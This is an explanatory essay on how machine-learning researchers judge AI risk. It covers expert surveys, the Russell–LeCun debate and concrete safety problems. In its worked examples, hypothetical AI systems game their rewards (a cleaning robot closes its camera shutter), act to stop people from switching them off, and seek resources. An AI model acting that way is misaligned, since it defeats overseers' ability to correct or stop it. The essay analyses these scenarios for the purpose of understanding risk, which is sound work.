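# Do machine-learning researchers fear malevolent AI, or only bounded technical risks?

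## What "malevolent AI" could mean, and who counts as a machine-learning researcher

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote. Most of today's AI is built this way. The people who do this work disagree about how dangerous advanced AI could become, and for more than a decade various groups have used surveys to try to measure this disagreement. Commentators cite the results to support opposite conclusions.

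In October 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause something as bad as human extinction. In summer 2024 a team at University College London asked thousands of researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

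*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, along with the personal estimates of well-known figures, as grounds for giving catastrophe scenarios "serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction". Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the UCL answers, responds to the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". ESPAI's question remains the standard measure. For example, in November 2026 researchers at Friedrich Schiller University Jena put it to 241 language models and compared the replies with ESPAI's in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

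Neither survey question mentions ill will. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in ESPAI and regretted it, complaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it dwells on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied that it matters whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she concedes that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine. One of the three versions of the extinction question gives a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, whether or not it wishes them harm.

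### Where the harm comes from

Malevolence means wanting to harm others as an end in itself. A robot that killed its makers because it had come to loathe them would be malevolent. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) described the films and novels in which machines become self-aware, rebel and decide to destroy humanity. He judged this scenario probably the least likely way for a dangerous AI to arise.

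In malicious use, the ill will is a person's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. One respondent to the UCL survey explicitly distinguished the machine from its user, dismissing a "SkyNet-like scenario" and worrying instead about how people use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

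A machine that someone deliberately builds to be hostile is a borderline case. Yampolskiy returned to this case in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), where he ranked an AI "made malevolent on purpose" as the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. It fits best under malicious use, since the ill will begins with the builder.

A system can also do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, with or without ill will. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a clear example. Researchers trained an agent in a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles with full skill but went to the wrong place, because the goal of collecting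 coins had not carried over.

That example helps answer an objection many people raise early, that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls that this was his main argument against the danger in January 2025. He now puts his arguments from that time in the bottom layer, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. We can see that the coin agent capably heads for a place its designers did not choose, even if we haven't settled whether it wants anything.

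Software can also simply fail. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut. This category also includes robustness failures, in which a system behaves badly because its inputs differ from those it was trained or tested on. A confused agent usually does nothing sensible. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin agent's kind of error may be worse, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

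Technical papers often use words that suggest ill will to describe AI that has none. Shah and colleagues call a misaligned AI "an adversary" and define misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. But they stretch "knowingly" to cover a bias the model has learned as something like an instinct, and a model that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful act is good. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classes as intentional killing by AI a story in which AI systems that run the economy end up harvesting the biosphere, including people, for building material and fuel. These systems kill on purpose, but only as a means, so by the definition above they are misaligned and not malevolent. A researcher who agrees that AI might "intentionally" kill people is therefore not necessarily saying that it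 would hate them.

"Misuse" also has more than one meaning. Shah and colleagues reserve it for a user who deliberately causes harm. The UCL team called that "malicious use" and used "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use. Karanam remarks that few respondents who worried about misuse specified who would do what. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks for *The AI Risk Repository* and found that authors across the field use the same word for different dangers and different words for the same danger. Their scheme records separately whether a human or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is intentional, where "intentional" means only that it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

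### How large the harm could be

The source of a harm does not determine its scale. Harms range in scale from bounded technical risk, a fault whose harm is limited and which ordinary engineering can repair, to existential risk. Critch and Tsimerman consider only scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. They sort these scenarios by source, according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI.

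The table crosses the two questions. The catastrophes are all hypothetical, and so is the spiteful robot.

| Source of harm | Limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ill will in the machine | A household robot breaks its owner's things out of spite | A machine that hates people sets out to kill them all |
| Malicious use by people | A fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice | A group uses AI to make and release lethal pathogens |
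| Wrong goal, competently pursued | A game agent goes to the place where the coin used to be | AI-run companies consume the biosphere for materials |
| Simple failure | A grid controller burns out a power line | An automated warning system mistakes a rocket launch for an attack and starts a nuclear war |

Asking whether researchers fear malevolent AI or only bounded technical risks leaves out people who expect a catastrophe from AI that bears nobody any ill will, and many who write about the subject hold that view. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend two parts of it. They argue that misaligned AI with general abilities poses catastrophic risks, and that well-aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think many current alignment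 techniques plausibly make the misuse problem worse.

Instrumental convergence is the usual argument for how a wrong goal could lead to what the third row's right-hand box describes. It is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. On this view, a program whose only goal is to solve a hard mathematics problem would have a reason to acquire more and more computers.

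Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard safety practices work well when no adversary is trying to defeat them. Some harms fall outside the four rows. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and changing any one of them would not have prevented the damage. Critch and Tsimerman describe a version in which machines take over the labour force and the economy, farmland goes to solar panels because they earn more, and most people starve though nobody intended it.

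### Who the "AI researchers" are

ESPAI surveys people who have published at leading venues. For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, which was every author they could find contact details for from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Earlier rounds covered two venues.

The UCL team sampled a broader group. Using arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review, it identified 165,226 people who wrote papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The group includes people at companies, researchers from other sciences who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI's effects. Over three-quarters of those who answered worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues describe other surveys that sampled different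 groups. One surveyed authors from Web of Science, an index of academic publications. Another surveyed members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, and the Pew Research Center questioned people it called "AI experts".

Staff at the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, are another separate group. Their warnings often reach the public through individuals. For example, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports one researcher's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. AI safety specialists, who study how to prevent catastrophes or keep AI systems under control, work inside and outside those companies. News reports may call any of these people "AI researchers".

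These groups are likely to give different answers. People choose their field partly because of their beliefs, so a safety specialist was probably worried before taking the job. Exposure to the arguments may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) links low familiarity with AI safety to low concern, but this correlation cannot establish whether reading about the danger causes worry or results from it. Company staff may see models before the public does, and they also have money and careers at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake. They also draw on the sociology of technology to predict that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed.

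The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a version of ESPAI's extinction question, and the audience's estimates were far higher than the researchers'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the likely reasons. The audience was a different population and had chosen to attend such an event. The organisers had added a qualification to the wording and offered ranges to pick from, whereas ESPAI let people type any number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. The changes in wording and format could each produce a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused only by the form of the question, but nobody can separate that here from the effect of who was in the audience.

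### How to read the numbers

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the median is 5%, while the mean, or ordinary average, is about 21% because the one high answer raises it. So when AI Impacts reports a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, this doesn't show that researchers agree on 5%, and a large minority could still have answered 10% or more.

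A response rate is the share of invited people who answered, so it depends on what counts as answering. The UCL team invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues report the response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4% when comparing it with ESPAI's 15%. The 7.6% figure is the closest match to ESPAI's, which counts everyone who entered any response.

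A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but it is vulnerable to non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. A thousand replies would be excellent evidence if they came from a random tenth of a profession, but nearly worthless if they came from its most anxious tenth. In a letter to the field's 100 most-cited people for an early survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom warned that the answers would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the letter. No large survey since has come near that standard, so the reliability of these surveys depends heavily on how organisers recruit people and whether they check who did not respond.

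A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to estimate from. An answer of 5% means roughly that the person thinks the event is as likely as drawing the one marked ticket out of twenty. Grace treats such answers as rough estimates, useful chiefly because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. People informally call their own figure for an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Two researchers can therefore give 5% and 20% yet expect the same future, if one counts only extinction and the other counts any permanent loss of human power.

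## Researchers' written arguments about ill will, wrong goals and ordinary faults

Survey probabilities come without reasons, but researchers have explained their views in committee reports, magazine columns, technical papers and at least one long public quarrel. Hardly anyone in these writings, worried or sceptical, expects a machine to hate people. They disagree about whether a badly chosen goal can make a machine dangerous without any hatred, and whether people would correct the goal in time.

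### Early arguments, 2009 to 2015

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought together a panel of leading researchers to think about where their work might lead. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of altering genes. The organisers liked the symbolism, but the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

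Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control or an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and also saw value in more research on how to check what complex systems might do, so that fewer would behave in ways their makers didn't expect. The report uses the word "malevolent" to describe people's purposes. The panel worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studies a person for a long time and then acts in secret, though the chairs knew of no such case yet.

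Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, recalls in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the members saw no great urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist. Five years later, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This is one well-placed person's impression, and he gives no count.

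Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made the case for worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to a discussion on the website Edge. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell therefore did not find it reassuring when experts called a possibility remote.

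Russell was concerned that machines are getting better at making decisions, where "better" means scoring higher on an objective that a person has specified. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define. He also argued that any sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and gain resources, because both help with its assigned task. He did not find spontaneous consciousness or evil intent convincing reasons to worry.

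Russell gave the first half of this argument a mathematical form. If a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the other variables to extremes. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

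For example, a delivery van's software might choose a speed v and a safety margin m, where v + m = 100, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If the objective is v alone, the best choice is v = 100 and m = 0. This requires no ill will towards safety, because reducing the margin is the only way to increase speed. Russell says "often" because if a wide margin didn't reduce speed, shrinking it would not improve the objective. His argument therefore depends on the things people forgot to mention competing with the things they asked for. A more capable optimiser has more actions available and so can find more of these trade-offs. AI Impacts later asked researchers about Russell's argument in ESPAI.

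Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal a few months later. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with trying to relieve overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, adding that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016). He saw a bigger danger in machines displacing workers faster than industrialisation had.

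One of the two arguments in Ng's comparison is that he could see no path by which the software he and his colleagues wrote would "turn evil". He added that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience. In his written version, *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng again names "evil superintelligence" as the thing not worth worrying about. Russell could agree with all of this, since his van example doesn't depend on AI being sentient or evil.

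Ng's other argument, about time, does bear on Russell's case. Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he pointed out that translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. That was a fair observation in 2015, but machine translation has improved enormously since, and his guess that human-level AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away is best read as a judgement from that time.

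Thomas Dietterich, who was president of AAAI in 2015, took a middle position. According to Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, he considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks more realistic dangers than machines that run amok. That October he published a fuller account with Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, urged computer scientists to concentrate on five classes of risk:

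- Bugs, which are harder to rule out when a program has learned its behaviour from data.
- Cyberattacks, for instance by someone who tampers with the training data.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a machine follows an instruction too literally. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
- Shared control between people and machines. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the state of the plane.
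- Effects on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

The speeding car has the same fault as Russell's example. Dietterich and Horvitz recognize this and remark that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They think an AI system should reason about what people mean and stop to ask for directions when necessary.

They judged the risk of losing control of intelligent machines to be very small and far off, but still wanted scientists to keep investigating it. They cited the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning algorithms as an argument against an intelligence explosion, but conceded that no formal work had explored the possibility deeply. They also noted that even a fairly stupid system would be dangerous if it were put in charge of financial markets or a machine that synthesises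 molecules without careful oversight.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

By 2016, the debate about AI risk had produced many parables but little that machine-learning researchers could test. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to offer something more testable in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building the system.

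This definition of "accident" sets no upper limit on harm. The paper counts misspecified goals in superintelligent agents as an extreme case, but it concentrates on smaller cases, on the grounds that discussions of the extreme one tend to become speculative and imprecise and that researchers can study the problem well without them. "Accident" here therefore covers more than bounded technical risks.

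They divide the subject into five problems and illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Cover a mess with something its camera can't see through |
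| Scalable oversight | A good check exists but costs too much to use often | Throw away a lost phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Trying out new actions does damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the one in training | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to causes that recur across very different systems, rather than to blunders that a more careful designer would avoid. One cause is that a robot can see the office only through its sensors, so designers end up rewarding what the sensors show. Another is that designers pick a measure that usually goes along with success, but stops doing so once a system optimizes hard for it. For example, a robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies, on the theory that clean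 offices use more bleach, may pour the bleach down the drain.

### How one wrong goal leads to a small fault or a large danger

The cleaning robot's designers want a clean office. As a stand-in for that goal, they might give the robot one point for every minute its camera shows no mess.

The first case is a weak office-cleaning robot that earns a point for each minute its camera shows no mess. In an hour, it can clean for 20 minutes and earn 40 points in the remaining time, or close the camera's shutter at once and earn 60. If training steers it towards whatever earns the most points, it will end up closing the shutter. The staff find a dirty office and an idle robot, open the shutter, and change the rule so that a closed shutter earns nothing. The harm is a day's dirt, so this is plainly a bounded technical risk.

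Amodei and colleagues said much the same about the relatively simple systems of 2016. Engineers who notice that an ad-placement program has gone wrong can replace it, losing some revenue. But the researchers expected the problem to get worse in agents that have more complicated rewards and act over longer periods, and they warned that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it.

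Now keep the rule and change the robot. This one plans a year ahead, predicts what the staff will do and can act through the building's computers. Closing the shutter is still the best way to earn points, but the robot's forecasts now include the moment when somebody opens it again. Let q be the chance that the staff step in, and G the number of points the robot would lose if they did. Let s be the chance that an attempt to stop them works, and c the number of points that the attempt costs. Stopping them pays whenever

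q × s × G > c.

An invented example shows how much capability matters here. Suppose the staff have an even chance of stepping in (q = 0.5) and a robot loses 30 points if it resists them. A weak robot that plans over ten hours has G = 600. If its attempt has a 1% chance of working, it gains 3 points on average and loses 30, so it does better by leaving the staff alone. A robot that plans over a year has G = 525,600. If its attempt has a 90% chance of working, it gains about 236,500 points on average and still loses 30.

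That formula has no term for anger or ambition. Money and extra computers would raise s, so the capable robot also has a reason to acquire them. A robot whose job was to fetch coffee or trade shares would have the same reason, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

The step from the dirty office to a catastrophe nevertheless depends on a number of premises, and all of them have to hold:

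1. The goal is still wrong. After fixing the shutter, the designers must have missed some other loophole in a much more capable system.
2. The system really does choose its actions by how many points they will bring. A robot that has merely picked up a habit of closing the shutter would have no reason to defend it.
3. The goal is open-ended. If the last point comes at noon, there is nothing to gain from still running at one o'clock.
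4. The system can predict that people may interfere and that this will cost it points.
5. It has a way to prevent this that is likely to work and costs less than it saves.
6. Nothing else restrains it, whether that is another term in the objective or a barrier outside the machine.
7. The harm grows beyond the building. A robot that locks out the cleaning supervisor is an expensive nuisance. For an existential risk, the system must gain from ever more control, and everyone else must fail to stop it.

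"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) addresses several of these premises. It suggests deliberately leaving a loophole in place and setting an alarm to go off if the agent uses it, but acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do something less obvious. It also describes cases where a person supplies the reward as particularly worrying, because the agent may then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it. None of this establishes that the premises are true of any real system, and a sceptic could dispute any of the seven.

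### Does a machine need a wish to dominate?

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the objection that reached the widest audience. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our ancestors, violent primates whose intelligence helped them dominate others and so have offspring. In their view, intelligence by itself no more creates that drive than horns do. Animals have survival instincts because they evolved by natural selection. AI systems did not, so they have no such instincts unless somebody builds them in.

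Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only competing males occasionally fight for access to females. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

This is a good argument against malevolent machines, but the researchers who made it didn't think AI was harmless. They expected people to turn it into weapons, and imagined that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. In terms of the previous section's table of harms, they reject catastrophe from ill will in the machine but accept catastrophe from malicious use by people. The remaining possibility is a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. They define intelligence as the ability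 to apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", so they already accept that intelligent machines pursue goals, which is where Russell's argument starts.

Russell replied when LeCun posted the article online, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in the form of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that picks an action, lands in a new situation and collects a reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has, in Russell's words, "no desire for power, no built-in emotions" and no survival instinct. A human may switch it off first, with probability p, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. It delivers the coffee for certain if it presses the button, and with probability 1 − p if it doesn't. The best plan therefore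 includes pressing the button whenever p is above zero, even if the human would have interfered only one time in a million.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. If pressing it loses the agent some fraction c of a coffee, the agent should press only when p is greater than c. Zador's objection is in effect that c is large. Killing people is risky because others will retaliate, and humans might build protector robots as well armed as the coffee robots. An all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch, so killing everyone would almost never be the best plan.

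Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He was right, since a force field around the switch is by definition a loss of control. But Zador's point does weaken the argument that loss of control leads to extinction, which people miss when they treat the two as the same.

LeCun had several answers of his own:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has any reason to protect itself.
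- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new safeguards later.
- Every machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, which have no intelligence at all.
- A machine built only to stop a rogue machine would beat it, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

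The remark about delivered coffee holds for goals that end. It doesn't apply to the cleaning robot, which earns points every minute, or to making as much money as possible on the stock market, a goal another participant had raised. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who moderated the exchange, understood Russell to be raising a problem with the defending machine, which would have weapons and might also have the wrong goal. LeCun replied that such machines would be like police with authority only over AI systems.

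LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. He compared building a powerful machine without them to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would do that. But a safeguard inside an objective is harder to get right than a brake. Three years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had examined an obvious one, a penalty for changing the environment. If designers measure change as distance from the starting state, the agent gains by resisting every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. A penalty on the agent's own influence can lead it to destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later. A cap on the total reward doesn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues proposed improvements to several of these ideas and didn't regard the problem as hopeless. But their examples count against LeCun's claim that simple terms in the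 objective would "easily" avoid the behaviour Russell feared.

LeCun also thought machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can directly modify a machine's objective, whereas laws and education can only influence a person from outside. He cited Facebook, which had once maximised clicks, found that this caused trouble, and stopped. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, even though nobody there was unbelievably stupid.

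The Facebook case supports each of them on a different premise. It shows that competent organisations do deploy wrong objectives at enormous scale, which LeCun had treated as far-fetched, but also that people noticed the fault and changed the objective, as he expected. It isn't evidence of what happens when software works against the change, because Facebook's didn't. Modifying the objective directly may also fail, because a system trained with the right formula can still end up with the wrong goal, as the coin-seeking game agent showed.

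LeCun's final argument was that sub-goals are much weaker drives than hard-wired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? The comparison is weak, because an orangutan has many built-in needs that pull in different directions, and it doesn't calculate which policy would best serve a single objective over a year. If future AI systems turn out to be more like orangutans in this respect, we will learn little about them from Russell's theorem about optimal agents. Whether they do depends on how training shapes real systems, and neither Russell's toy problem nor LeCun's orangutan example could settle that.

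Bengio thought the disagreement was about how much risk each side would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. This seems only partly right, because LeCun and Russell also disagreed about the facts. LeCun said that he saw no high risk of building an existential threat by accident, and that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell thought the problem might have no solution as the field posed it.

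Bengio added a worry that neither had discussed much, which was that even if safe designs exist, one careless or power-hungry person could release an unsafe machine. He also thought that he and LeCun were discussing something quite different from the Terminator stories in the media. Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values is important and unsolved.

LeCun ended the 2019 exchange by complaining that, until someone had even a hint of a design for autonomous and non-trivially intelligent machines, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies had not yet begun selling general-purpose language models that people can use as agents. Russell's position was already firm, and he develops it in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He sees very little chance that people can state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial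 settings such as a chessboard. He therefore proposes, as he had in the exchange with LeCun, that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain about what people value has a reason to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it doesn't know.

### AI as normal technology

More recent sceptics say less about what goes on inside the machine. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They object to both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as something close to a separate species.

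Many readers took "normal" to mean more than this, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that people drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that summer, may not have understood it, because the thesis never depended on AI being weak. They compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, and explained why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

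Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The paper charts views of AI by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. It calls someone who believes in the transformation but dismisses the bottlenecks a "technological determinist", and puts many heads of AI companies in this group. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change.

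Their argument applies mostly to the later premises of the cleaning-robot case. Whatever the robot's objective, somebody has to connect it to the building's computers, and somebody else has to let it run for a year without checking. If institutions hand over this authority slowly, people will see many small failures before a large one becomes possible. This would also explain why Kapoor and colleagues call alignment only one part of a broad set of defences. They say the most neglected part is currently resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and they want it to become central. Resilience would also help against malicious use, which work on the machine's goals may do little to prevent.

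Critics think this understates how different AI is from earlier tools. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, written a year after the original, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Its author admits sharing that wish and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. The essay may be right about people's motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether the thesis is correct.

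Russell's work offers a more substantial reply. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and prevent interference. Cautious institutions would then protect people only as long as the machine could not get around them. Kapoor and colleagues would probably call this technological determinism. Each side can therefore argue that the other has yet to prove its central premise.

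In pursuit of clicks, Facebook gave a flawed objective to a system that served billions of people, and the slowness of institutions did little to stop it. A cheap and profitable product can spread before people have taken enough care with it. But years of use at that scale also exposed the fault while people could still change the objective, which is roughly what those who hold the normal-technology view expect to happen.

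## Surveys that ask for the probability of catastrophe

Few researchers have explained in writing why they fear or dismiss a catastrophe, and those few may not be typical. Surveys reach many more people but mostly collect numbers without arguments. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024, and the rest of the title summarizes the main findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that year's questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Critics have mostly argued about the 2023 results.

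### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, Katja Grace's team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at six venues. Sandkühler and colleagues report that the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and that 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. For the 2022 round, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) responded.

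The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Mentioning it might have attracted people with strong views on catastrophe and put off people who find the subject silly. Recipients could still have guessed the topic, because the letter included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. To draw in people with no special interest in the subject, the team also offered $50 to one pilot group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. It estimated that the survey would take about 16 minutes. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

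The survey software assigned most questions at random to only some of the respondents, which kept the survey short and let the team test different wordings. If two random groups answer two versions of a question differently, by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible. AI Impacts explains that only about a quarter of respondents answered one question about extinction because the others received a different version, and that 95% of all respondents answered some version. Some readers have mistakenly concluded from the lower figure that the rest refused to answer.

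Two kinds of question concern catastrophe. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist" and say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing), "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

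The other kind asks about extinction directly. All three versions open with "What probability do you put on", then give a cause, and then continue "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in these words:

- The open version gives the cause as "future AI advances".
- The control version gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
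- The hundred-year version repeats the open version and adds "within the next 100 years".

### What researchers answered

| Question in 2023 | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, open version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |

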